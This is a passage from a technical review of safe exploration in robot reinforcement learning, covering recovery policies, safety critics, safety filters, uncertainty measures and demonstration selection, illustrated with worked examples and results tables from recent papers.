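The proofs behind all four methods assume that the true dynamics lie inside the confidence band. Gaussian processes provide such a band if their assumptions hold, but they need computation that grows with the cube of the number of data points. The race car also needed a history of recent measurements and commands to cope with delays, which gave SBSRL's model 45 inputs. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL therefore use neural ensembles for their harder tasks. Vignola and colleagues call their own neural version an "empirical heuristic" that is not covered by the theorems.

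An ensemble's uncertainty band may be much too narrow. In the dynamics model that Singh studied, the ensemble's spread was 31 times too small over 100 steps. Suppose a robot running SOOPER has used 6 of its budget of 10, and the predicted remaining cost is 2. With the right spread, it might add 6.2 for uncertainty, and the backup would take over because the total of 14.2 exceeds the budget. With a spread 31 times too small, it would add only 0.2, for a total of 8.2, and continue.

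The theorems also require much more caution than the experiments used. SOOPER's proof sets the weight of the uncertainty charge at

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ,

where C is usually the highest possible cost per step, γ the discount factor, n the number of state components and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 7, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 7,200. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add 7.2 to the forecast at every step, and a budget of 10 would be gone after two steps. In practice, engineers have to choose a workable value. When Wendl and colleagues tried several in simulation, higher values satisfied the constraint more reliably and lower ones earned more reward.

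SBSRL has a similar problem with the number of sampled models. Its proof requires at least one of them to be close to the true dynamics in every component of the state. Suppose a random sample has a 10% chance of being close enough in any one component. For a system with four components, the chance of being close enough in all of them is 1 in 10,000, so SBSRL would need about 30,000 samples to be 95% sure of having one that is. For the race car's seven components, it would need about 30 million. The neural version used five networks, with no guarantee that any of them was close to the true dynamics. Five were enough to keep the simulated pole and cart within their limit. Larger ensembles left a wider margin but earned slightly less reward.

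Even the tests with Gaussian processes did not follow the theory exactly. In its main experiments, SBSRL drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following each sampled model through the whole rollout. The proof does not cover this shortcut, though the shortcut caused no violations in a separate comparison.

The proofs also assume that the computer finds a policy that satisfies the constraint, but training a neural network gives only an approximate solution. ActSafe used an optimizer that penalizes policies more and more steeply as they approach the limit. When As and colleagues replaced it with a more common one and changed nothing else, the robot no longer stayed within the limit throughout learning. ActSafe's safety in those tests therefore depended on its optimizer as well as its pessimism about the model.

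## What takes over when an exploring robot nears danger?

A plan that looks safe in a dynamics model can still go wrong on the robot, for example because the model's confidence band is too narrow. Many exploring robots therefore have a second component that can interrupt the exploring policy mid-rollout, as SOOPER's backup policy does. This component needs to detect approaching danger and have a better action to take.

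### Learned warnings

Leave No Trace, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one policy to do the task and another to bring the robot back to its starting state. An ensemble of networks predicts whether the second policy could still succeed. If success looks unlikely, the robot gives up on the task and heads back.

Recovery RL, which Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, uses a safety critic. This is a network that estimates the risk of a later failure if the robot takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy acts instead. The critic learns from recorded steps, each with a cost c of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its estimate Q should satisfy

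Q(state, action) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(next state, next action)].

With a discount γ of 0.9, an action certain to lead to failure one step later scores 0.9, and one certain to lead to failure ten steps later scores 0.35. A low threshold therefore gives an earlier warning but interrupts more harmless actions.

A critic can badly underestimate the risk of actions the robot has never tried. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train the critic to overestimate that risk instead. They push its estimates up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions already in the data, so actions that the policy favors but the robot hasn't tried look more dangerous than they probably are. At each step, the robot draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. There is no recovery policy,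 so if all of them lead into a wall, the robot still takes one.

In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. An adapted version of Leave No Trace also got close to zero failures, but later in training. Even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted probability of failure to zero, the robots failed quite a few times early on, before the critic had learned what led to failures. They point out that a robot cannot avoid failure entirely if failing is its only source of information about danger.

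### Recovery on a real arm

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, collected examples of failure before the robot started practicing. The robot was a Franka arm with a policy already trained on demonstrations, and they wanted to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as breaking a fragile object or knocking a ball out of reach. They trained a recovery policy on demonstrations of escaping near-failures, and a world model (a dynamics model that works with compressed observations) on both successful and failed attempts.

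While the arm practices, the world model simulates the next few steps of the task policy and adds up the predicted risk. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action. The world model and recovery policy stay fixed during practice.

In three tasks, the arm pushed an object around a wall, pushed one while a person moved an obstacle, and kicked a ball across uneven turf. Over training sessions of 50 episodes, it had 73.1% fewer failures on average than with the same learning method without protection. Li and colleagues counted failing steps rather than failed episodes, so one long failure could outweigh several short ones. The protected policy ended with a higher reward on two tasks and a slightly lower one on the third. But it had started higher on all three, so the evidence for better performance is weaker than the evidence for fewer failures.

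A person spent 30 to 60 minutes per task giving demonstrations, including some time steering the arm into failures so that the world model could learn to predict them. Causing a failure on purpose is reasonable when the failure is a ball leaving the field, but not when it would destroy the arm.

In simulation, the method reduced the number of failed episodes by an average of 43.6%, but many episodes still failed. The table shows the number of failed episodes during a million steps of practice, and the results when Li and colleagues replaced one component at a time.

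| Task | Full method | Critic from Recovery RL instead of the world model | Planner instead of the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both replacements fell furthest behind the full method with the rolling ball. Simulating the next few steps seems to help most when objects keep moving after the robot touches them.

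### When another controller takes the actions

An interruption also changes what the policy learns. Suppose a four-legged robot leans too far forward, a recovery controller restores its balance, and the robot walks on and earns a high reward. If the learning algorithm treats the controller's actions as the policy's, it credits the policy for actions the policy did not choose. Recovery RL instead records the action the policy proposed. This makes sense for the algorithm Recovery RL was designed for, but in algorithms that assume the current policy produced all the data, it would associate the dangerous lean with the high reward.

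*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects this bias in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm of that kind. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each step by the probability that the policy would take the action, divided by the probability that the recovery controller would. But many recovery controllers always choose the same action in a given state. With continuous motor commands, such a controller has no probability density, so the ratio is undefined.

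SafeExplorer avoids the ratio altogether. PPO adjusts the policy's weights θ to make rollouts with high rewards more likely. Suppose the policy π chose the first and third actions of a rollout and the recovery controller μ chose the second. The logarithm of the rollout's probability is then

log π(a₁ | s₁) + log μ(a₂ | s₂) + log π(a₃ | s₃) + terms for the robot's dynamics.

Only the terms with π depend on θ, so the others disappear when the algorithm takes the derivative. This leaves

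gradient = E[(∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₃ | s₃)) × total reward].

The sum no longer includes the recovery action, but the action's consequences still affect the total reward. The policy therefore gets no credit for the recovery but can still learn that its first action made the recovery necessary. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gradient is unbiased for the reward that the policy and the recovery controller earn together, even if the controller has no probability density. The policy may earn less without the controller.

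Failure-Aware RL also trains its task policy on the recovery policy's actions. Li and colleagues argue that this improves learning because it replaces risky actions with better ones. Their proof assumes that the recovery policy nearly always acts safely and that safe actions earn more than risky ones.

SafeExplorer also gives the robot no task reward during a recovery, so a successful recovery of k steps multiplies the value of the state it leads to by γᵏ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 20-step recovery reduces that value by about 18%. The policy also learns to imitate the recovery controller, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

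### How much a recovery controller helps

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots, including Unitree's four-legged Go1. The recovery controller took over whenever the robot's height or tilt strayed too far from upright standing, and the permitted range widened during training. Over 16 million steps, the Go1 fell an average of 830 times, compared with 17,458 with ordinary PPO. With a version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO, it fell 1,753 times and earned much less reward.

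The robot also fell while its recovery controller was learning. Counting those falls reduces the Go1's improvement from 21-fold to 2.8-fold, although an engineer who reuses the controller can spread the extra falls over several training runs. Still, 830 falls would be far too many for most physical robots. Daneshmand and colleagues present their work as a better way to calculate the gradient, not as proof that training from scratch on hardware is practical.

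Results on the other two robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, depended heavily on the recovery controller. On Ant, between 9% and 30% of recoveries failed when the researchers replayed them, but SafeExplorer still reached the target reward with all ten random seeds. Versions that did not limit imitation to successful recoveries reached it with two seeds at most. The corrected gradient was not enough by itself. On HalfCheetah, it gave the lowest reward of any version until the researchers added the calculated recovery values.

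On another robot, Walker2D, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO without recovery. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before relying on it in training.

### When failure can still be avoided

A safety filter checks every proposed action and replaces any that could lead to failure. Intervening only when the robot is about to touch something is often too late. For example, if an arm carries a cup toward a cupboard at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 m to stop. If it is still moving at 1 m/s when it is 0.05 m from the cupboard, a collision is certain. The filter tries to keep the robot inside the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which some policy can still avoid failure.

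One way to find this set is to calculate a safety value V for each state:

V(state) = min{margin now, highest V the robot can reach next}.

The margin might be the distance to the cupboard. V is then the smallest distance the arm would reach if it did everything possible to stay clear, and a negative V means that a collision is unavoidable. When the arm is 0.15 m from the cupboard and moving toward it at 1 m/s, V is 0.05 m. If the task policy's next action would keep the arm moving at that speed for another 0.1 seconds, the arm would be 0.05 m from the cupboard and V would be −0.05 m, so the filter brakes instead.

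Engineers can calculate V on a grid if the system has few state variables and known dynamics. A robot arm that relies on camera images has neither, so its filter has to use a learned model.

### Uncertainty as a hazard

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter for a Franka arm that plays Jenga. The filter uses a world model, which can be badly wrong about failures missing from its training data. In one simulated example, the training data contained no images of a car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicted a path into that area, the next predicted image showed the car somewhere safe. A filter that trusted this prediction would have approved the path.

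Seo and colleagues' filter treats high uncertainty as another kind of failure. It calculates V from a combined margin:

margin = min{distance from known failures, κ × (ε − u)}.

Here u is the epistemic uncertainty about the latest step, measured by an ensemble, and κ puts the two quantities on a similar scale. The highest permitted uncertainty, ε, is a conformal threshold. Because V accounts for future states, the filter can intervene before the robot reaches an uncertain one.

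How well the filter recognizes unsafe states depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a test with a simulated car whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognized 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3.

They then had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three, in 1,000 runs for each filter.

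| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating epistemic uncertainty as a hazard led to a third fewer failures than the simpler filter. Including aleatoric uncertainty as well prevented slightly more failures, but it stopped the arm from finishing its task in over a quarter of runs. Even with the best balance between preventing failures and finishing the task, one run in five ended in failure.

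For the real arm, Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 recorded attempts, 90 of which had failed. The filter let a person steer the arm through careful moves but intervened when the movements became erratic. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, fewer failed with this filter than with one that guarded only against known failures.

As with other conformal thresholds, the statistical guarantee limits false alarms, not the arm's failure rate. The filter assumes that the arm starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing distracting appears in the camera images.

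### The filter blocks the data

This filter keeps the robot away from the high epistemic uncertainty that uncertainty-guided exploration sends it toward. Suppose the limit ε is 1, and an arm's uncertainty is 0.1 for a familiar mug, 0.8 for a heavier mug and 3 for a wine glass. An intrinsic reward for uncertainty steers the arm toward the glass, but the filter blocks the attempt. The arm collects no data about the glass, so its uncertainty stays at 3 and the filter blocks the next attempt too, even if the arm could have lifted the glass without breaking it.

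Turning the filter off would remove the protection where the model is least reliable. Seo and colleagues suggest using uncertainty as an intrinsic reward to improve the world model, but leave how to explore safely to future work.

One solution may be for the arm to lift the heavier mug, which the filter permits. The resulting data may bring other heavy objects within the limit, in a process similar to safe-set expansion.

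*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called Dyna-SAuR. It trains a dynamics model on the data collected so far. It then trains a filter, using only simulated rollouts, to avoid both failures and states where the model is too uncertain. A task policy trains with this filter in place and collects new data, and the cycle repeats. As the model becomes accurate over a larger region, each new filter can be less restrictive.

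The filter draws a boundary through the possible commands and permits only those on one side. For a single motor with commands from −1 to 1, it might output a number u between 0 and 1, which permits every command of at least 2u − 1. With u = 0.25, the lowest permitted command is −0.5, so the filter changes a proposed −0.8 to −0.5. Raising u to 0.75 raises the lowest permitted command to 0.5. A negative u sets an upper limit instead. A filter could avoid failure by forbidding almost everything, so training also penalizes restrictive boundaries.

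Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation with ten random seeds per task. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal far from the states in its initial data. The permitted region grew until the cart could reach the goal, with no more than one failure in any training run. In this task and in a walking task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison methods. An unprotected method earned more reward on both tasks.

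The walking robot, whose state has 17 dimensions, stopped improving partway through training. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the permitted region grows too slowly when there are many dimensions. Dyna-SAuR does not seek out the most informative states within the region, and the researchers suggest adding active exploration of the dynamics. The method also needs some initial data, which someone has to collect without its protection.

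### When no action passes the filter

If a model is uncertain enough about every available action, a cautious filter rejects them all. Most methods then need a backup controller. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) instead has the robot explore until it finds an action that the filter can approve.

Their filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a drone, h could be its height above the ground. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter near the edge:

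rate of change of h ≥ −α(h).

With α(h) = 2h, the drone may descend at up to 2 m/s when it is 1 m above the ground, but only at up to 0.2 m/s at 0.1 m.

Since the dynamics are unknown, a Gaussian process predicts the rate of change for each command, with a confidence band. Normally the filter approves a command only if the lower end of its band meets the limit plus a small margin. In the table's example, the rate must be at least −0.2 m/s, including that margin.

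| Command | Lower bound (m/s) | Prediction (m/s) | Upper bound (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More thrust | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Same thrust | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Less thrust | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

No command passes the filter, so the drone tries the one with the highest upper bound, which is more thrust. If the measurement narrows that command's band to between 0.2 and 0.4, the command passes and normal filtering resumes. The choice is optimistic, as in OPAX, but about safety instead of information. The robot explores only to find a safe action and stops exploring once it has one.

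Capone and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot stays safe and needs only a finite number of exploratory measurements. They assume that the kernel is suitable, the function h is known, and a good enough command always exists. They also assume that the robot can measure and update its model fast enough to find that command before reaching the edge of the safe region.

The last condition is hard to meet. In the main simulations, the robot updated its model up to 100,000 times a second, while the race car that SOOPER and SBSRL trained received 60 commands a second. At that higher rate, a simulated car following another vehicle no longer needed to explore after about 6 seconds, and a simulated drone after about 2. In 100 runs from different starting states, the method failed less often than random commands, but it could still fail at slower rates.

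### Permission for a single maneuver

A robot can also make a separate decision about whether to explore each time it updates its plan. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Dual-gatekeeper. Dual control means controlling a system while also learning about it. The method generates several informative maneuvers, each with a backup plan for continuing the mission afterwards. It discards any combination that fails a safety check or would push the mission's total cost over a budget, then selects the remaining one that should reduce uncertainty the most. If none remains, the robot continues with the safe plan it already had.

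Naveed and colleagues apply this to a drone with unknown air resistance and a race car with unknown tire friction. Suppose the friction coefficient lies between 0.5 and 0.9. During a swerve, the car measures twice the coefficient, with an error of at most 0.1. A reading of 1.5 then means the coefficient is between 0.7 and 0.8, so the car can take corners faster without risking a skid. If the budget allows a delay of 2 seconds, the car may make a swerve that delays it by 1 second, but not one that delays it by 3 seconds, however informative that swerve would be.

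The safety check can cover every value in the unknown constants' range and every disturbance up to a known maximum, or it can test random samples and accept a small probability of failure. Either way, the engineer has to know the equations of motion except for those constants, and the robot has to observe its full state. This is realistic for a drone or a race car, but not for an arm picking up a paper cup for the first time, because the engineer doesn't have such equations for that task.

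### Limits, stops and people

Simpler protective measures need no learned model. A force limit makes an arm stop or give way when it presses too hard, but it reacts only after contact, which may be too late for a wine glass. A workspace limit keeps the gripper inside a fixed box. It doesn't restrict objects the gripper pushes, so a ball can still roll off the table, and it doesn't protect fragile objects inside the box.

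An emergency stop halts the motors, which is usually safe for an arm above an empty counter. But a drone would fall, and an arm that stopped while tilting a jug would keep pouring. Someone or something also has to trigger the stop in time.

A person at the switch can recognize hazards that nobody wrote down, as the monitor who walked with the sidewalk robot could. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) list fatigue, inconsistent response times and labor costs as drawbacks. People also react more slowly than robots. If a person takes half a second to respond, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 50 cm, and the race car carries out 30 commands.

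Liu and colleagues replaced the person with fixed rules based on a single demonstration of the task, in which an operator keeps the arm well away from obstacles. During training, if the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the system guides it back to within 5 mm. If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The interventions end once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of them.

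These rules were tested on six tasks with real Franka and UR5 arms, including inserting plugs and hanging up a spoon. After eight minutes of training, the robot inserted a USB plug in all 50 attempts with the rules turned off. The same learning method trained without interventions succeeded in 20 of 50, even though it started with 20 demonstrations. On five of the six tasks, training with the automatic rules reached a perfect success rate at least as quickly as training with a person's interventions.

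The rules compare only the gripper's position with the recorded path. They would not detect a dropped spoon, a person's hand or an obstacle moved into the way since the demonstration. While active, they also keep the robot close to that path, which makes practice safer but the training data less varied.

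## Does data gathered under uncertainty make a better robot?

Rules that hold an arm close to a demonstrated path make practice safer, but they limit what the arm can learn. With general-purpose manipulation policies, researchers often avoid this trade-off by using uncertainty to choose which demonstration a person gives next. For example, the arm can flag a wine glass as a gap in its training, and an operator then demonstrates the grip by remote control, so the arm doesn't have to risk snapping the stem to learn how to hold it.

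This removes much of the danger of collecting data on an unfamiliar object, but the new policy must eventually run by itself, and its first attempts can still fail. Demonstrations also take human time, and they mostly show success, so the robot learns little about what a slip or a collision looks like.

### Measuring disagreement between two policies

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026) describes SAVE, a procedure for choosing demonstrations for flow-matching VLAs. Its uncertainty score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), measures how much two policies differ in the small adjustments they make to turn random numbers into movements. The two policies come from fine-tuning one pretrained model twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time, because training two large policies from scratch would cost too much.

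Let s run from 0, when the action is pure noise, to 1, when it is finished. At a half-finished action xₛ, the two networks propose adjustments v₁(xₛ) and v₂(xₛ). Römer and colleagues prove that the difference between the two policies' distributions of actions is

D(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × E‖v₁(xₛ) − v₂(xₛ)‖² ds,

where xₛ comes from the first policy's path. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaged over pairs of policies, it gives an approximate upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. With N adjustments, the integral becomes a sum that a computer can evaluate:

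VFD = 1/(2N) × Σᵢ Σₛ s/(1 − s) × average of ‖v₁(xₛ⁽ⁱ⁾) − v₂(xₛ⁽ⁱ⁾)‖².

Here i is 1 or 2, depending on which policy's path the half-finished actions come from, and the average is over a small batch of random starts.

The factor s/(1 − s) gives the most weight to late adjustments, when little noise remains. With ten adjustments, it rises from 0 at the first to 9 at the last. If the networks differed by the same amount at every adjustment, the last one would account for 47% of the score.

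VFD also works for tasks that have several good solutions. Suppose an arm can pass a bottle on the left (−1) or the right (+1), and two policies have both learned to choose each side half the time. Actions drawn independently from each policy differ by 1 on average, even though the policies are identical. VFD is 0 because it compares the networks at the same partly generated action.

To check the score, Römer and colleagues compared each task's average VFD with the policy's success rate on LIBERO-Long, another name for the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Tasks with higher uncertainty tended to have lower success rates. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA, another VLA, and only 0.44 for FastWAM, a much larger policy built on a video model. On each policy, VFD had the strongest correlation of all the scores they tested.

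An operator can also use the same score as a failure alarm during a rollout. On a real arm working among unfamiliar background objects, it flagged 60% of failed rollouts and 13% of successful ones. When the arm had to put a Lego brick in a drawer, it flagged only 30% of failures. Calculating the score added 89 milliseconds to the 170 the policy needed to plan its next movements. An operator could take over when alerted, but could not rely on the alarm to prevent every accident.

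### Choosing a task, then a scene

SAVE starts with a pool of possible starting scenes for each task. A scene consists of camera images, the arm's position and an instruction, so the computer can score it without moving the robot. Each round then has four steps:

1. Average the VFD of each task's scenes to get the task's uncertainty, U.
2. Draw a task at random, with a probability proportional to U^τ.
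3. Within that task, pick the scene with the highest VFD and request a demonstration that starts there.
4. After a batch of five or ten requests, fine-tune both policies on a mixture of old and new data.

The setting τ controls how strongly SAVE favors uncertain tasks. Suppose three tasks have uncertainties of 1, 2 and 4.

| τ | Task with U = 1 | Task with U = 2 | Task with U = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
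| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 15% | 83% |

A simpler rule would always request a demonstration for the most uncertain scene in the whole pool. Römer and colleagues argue that this would use too many demonstrations on a few odd scenes and neglect most of the tasks. For example, the five most uncertain scenes might all show wine glasses lying on their sides. One demonstration could teach the policy most of what it needs to handle them, but the uncertainty scores don't change until the next round of training, so the operator would give four more. Choosing only from the most uncertain task has the same weakness, because an unfamiliar task may be easy after one or two examples.

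This reasoning is sound, but the experiments don't show where concentration begins to hurt. SmolVLA's final success rate was 58% at τ = 0, 59% at τ = 1 and 67% at τ = 2.5, the highest value tested. A larger τ might have done even better.

### What SAVE gained

On LIBERO-Long, the policies started with demonstrations of 30 other household tasks and three of the ten target tasks. They then received five more demonstrations in each of 15 rounds. Römer and colleagues also used Push-T, a simpler simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The table shows average success over the last three rounds, across ten training runs for Push-T and three for each of the others.

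| Test | Random choice | Most varied images | Best other uncertainty method | SAVE with VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, SmolVLA | 53% | 53% | 61% | 66% |
| LIBERO-Long, X-VLA | 45% | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| LIBERO-Long, FastWAM | 65% | 64% | 72% | 75% |
| Push-T | 46% | 51% | 54% | 59% |

SmolVLA needed an average of 30 demonstrations to reach 50% success when SAVE chose them, and 43 when they were chosen at random. When the researchers retrained SmolVLA from its original weights, with SAVE's chosen demonstrations making up half of the data, it reached 71% success, so the benefit did not depend on training in many small rounds.

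Part of SAVE's lead may come from tuning. The researchers chose τ based on final success on the same ten tasks, while random choice has no such setting. At τ = 1, SAVE reached 59% final success, slightly below the 61% of AMF, an earlier method for choosing demonstrations that was also tuned.

Most of the gain came from the choice of task. Favoring uncertain tasks raised success by 11 percentage points, while favoring uncertain scenes within them added only about 3. This fits Keller and colleagues' finding that a high score on the benchmark depends mainly on recognizing which tasks lack data. Their kernel-variance heads match SAVE's score with far less computation. A rule that simply favored the tasks with the fewest demonstrations would therefore be a useful comparison. It might do nearly as well on this benchmark, but it would not help with a familiar task in an unfamiliar kitchen.

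Römer and colleagues also tested SAVE on a real Franka arm. The three tasks were putting a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on three others, and placing a Lego brick in a drawer and closing it. Each task had two or three phases, with partial credit for each phase completed. After 150 demonstrations, average success was 47% with SAVE, 8 to 25 percentage points higher than with the three alternatives. At the smaller demonstration budgets tested, the alternatives needed at least 30 more demonstrations to match SAVE's success rate, if they matched it at all.

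Random choice was the second-best method on the real arm. It beat both choosing visually varied scenes and SAVE with a different uncertainty score, although that version of SAVE had come second to VFD in several simulated tests. The best method's 8-point lead over random choice is uncertain because each evaluation used only 30 rollouts. If every rollout were either a success or a failure, the difference between two such evaluations would typically vary by about 13 points by chance.

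Fewer demonstrations do not always mean less work. In these experiments, every method drew its demonstrations from an existing collection, so nobody had to arrange a requested scene. In a real kitchen, someone would have to photograph many possible scenes and then rebuild the chosen one. If an ordinary demonstration took two minutes, including setup, the 43 random demonstrations would take 86 minutes. SAVE's 30 would be quicker only if they averaged less than about 2.9 minutes each, including the time spent taking photographs.

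### Help in the middle of a task

SAVE assesses a task from its first image, so, as Römer and colleagues point out, it can miss difficult contact that comes later in scenes that look simple. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) instead collects demonstrations from uncertain states that the policy reaches during its own rollouts. This resembles DAgger, but the expert helps only where a detector predicts that the policy needs it.

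INSIGHT is a detector that predicts whether π₀-FAST needs help. π₀-FAST is a VLA that outputs its movements as a string of symbols, much as a language model outputs words, and INSIGHT bases its predictions on the probabilities that the policy assigns to those symbols. It was trained on real rollouts in which each step was labeled by whether the robot needed help, so its signal combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with information about past difficulties.

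The policy initially succeeded in 59.8% of trials on LIBERO-10. Karli and Fitzgerald collected new data for the five weakest tasks, where success averaged 32%. When the detector first raised an alarm in a rollout, they reset the simulator to that moment and recorded an expert finishing the task. For comparison, they collected an equal number of ordinary demonstrations of the same tasks from the beginning. They added each set to the original data and fine-tuned the policy.

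| Training data added | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| Demonstrations from uncertain states | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

The ordinary demonstrations made almost no difference. As with the racing kart in the DAgger experiment, more examples of what the policy could already do didn't teach it to recover.

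The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Karli and Fitzgerald saved each policy at several points during training and reported the result for whichever version scored best on the test tasks. They tested 20 versions of the policy trained with uncertainty-guided data but only seven of the policy trained with ordinary demonstrations, so the first had more chances of a lucky score. At the seven points where they tested both, the policy with uncertainty-guided data averaged 64.8% and the other averaged 57.1%, a gap of about 8 percentage points instead of 12. The policy with uncertainty-guided data did better at six of those points and tied at the other.

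The advantage also depended on how the data was scaled. Training software rescales the robot's positions and movements using statistics from a dataset, and the results above used statistics that included the new demonstrations. With the original statistics, the success rates were 61.6% and 60.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the old scaling kept the policy close to its previous behavior, so it couldn't learn much from either kind of data.

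Karli and Fitzgerald also tried recording every uncertain state in a rollout and collecting a demonstration from each. This took more demonstrations but raised overall success to only 68.4%, which was not significantly different from the result with one demonstration per rollout. This is encouraging for safety because a robot that stops at the first alarm avoids the later, possibly worse states and apparently loses little useful data.

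On a real robot, a person would have to be ready to take over, because nobody can reset a kitchen to the moment before a cup tipped over. False alarms would waste that person's time, and missed alarms would leave gaps in the data. The study measured task success but not working hours, safety violations or the length of the demonstrations. A recovery that begins halfway through a task may be shorter than a full demonstration, but the person also spends time waiting for an alarm.

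### Why new data can erase old skills

When Karli and Fitzgerald trained the policy on the new demonstrations alone, overall success fell from 59.8% to 28.4%. On the five tasks without new data, it dropped from 87.6% to 56.4%. On the five tasks they had meant to improve, it fell to 0.4%, or one success in 250 attempts. These results are from the best saved version, and further training made performance worse.

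Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A VLA uses the same weights for many tasks, and training changes them to reduce errors on the current data. If that data contains only crooked cups, training doesn't penalize a change that spoils the grasp of an upright one. Data gathered under uncertainty is especially likely to cause forgetting because it leaves out what the policy already does well. The collapse on the five target tasks probably has a related cause. Their new demonstrations began partway through the task, so the policy had few examples of how to start.

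Mixing in old data, known as replay, puts the missing penalty back. If a fraction λ of the training examples comes from the old data, the policy minimizes

loss = λ × error on old data + (1 − λ) × error on new data.

A weight change that improves recoveries but makes ordinary grasps worse now raises the first term. SAVE used λ = 0.5 for its VLAs, so half of the examples came from earlier training. The new demonstrations can still influence training when old data makes up a large share of the examples, because the software can draw each new one many times.

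The replayed old data has to include the skills the policy should keep. In *RECALL*, replaying all the original data led to the 72.4% success rate. Replaying only the LIBERO-10 demonstrations gave 68.6%, which was not significantly lower overall. Replaying old data from only the five tasks that also had new data gave 63.2% overall, and success on the other five tasks fell to 83.6%, slightly below its starting rate.

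Replay requires access to the old data, which a company that buys a trained policy may not have. One alternative is to take much smaller training steps. Another, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

loss = error on new data + λ × Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ,old)².

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, θⱼ is a weight, and Fⱼ estimates how sensitive the policy's predictions on the old data are to that weight. Karli and Fitzgerald tried both methods on the new demonstrations alone. Small steps gave an overall success rate of 62.8%, and elastic weight consolidation gave 61.4%. Both kept the old skills, mainly by limiting how much the policy changed, but hardly improved the five weak tasks, where success was 34% and 32% respectively.

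Forgetting also matters for safety, because an arm that learns to rescue a tilted glass may get worse at carrying an upright one. After each update, engineers need to repeat the tests that the old policy passed, including those for tasks with no new data.

### Letting the robot play instead

*PlayWorld* instead reduces human time by letting a real arm collect data alone for hours. It aims to train a video model that predicts what the cameras will see after a given movement. A policy can then practice inside the model.

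The researchers considered rewarding the arm for finding movements that the video model could not predict, as Plan2Explore does in simulation. They call this appealing in theory but found it hard to make reliable on a real robot. The video model changes as new data arrives, so the reward for the same movement changes too. Frequent updates take a lot of computing, and the shifting reward makes it harder for people to monitor the robot and keep it safe. *PlayWorld* gives these as practical reasons, without an experiment comparing the two approaches.

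Their system varies the instructions instead. A vision-language model looks at the table and proposes a short task, such as putting the carrot in the bowl, which π0.5 then attempts. The vision-language model is prompted to vary its verbs and names, so it might ask the arm to slide the carrot near the "beige container". Unfamiliar wording makes π0.5 behave less predictably, and the arm misses objects, drops them or knocks them together. Because these movements still come from a trained policy, they resemble a working robot's movements more closely than random jitter would.

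The arm could practice for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight. Limits on each joint prevented drastic motions, and the system kept the arm within a conservative workspace. When an object drifted toward the edge of the arm's reach, the vision-language model sent the arm a command to move it back to the middle of the table. People sometimes checked on the arm or reset the scene.

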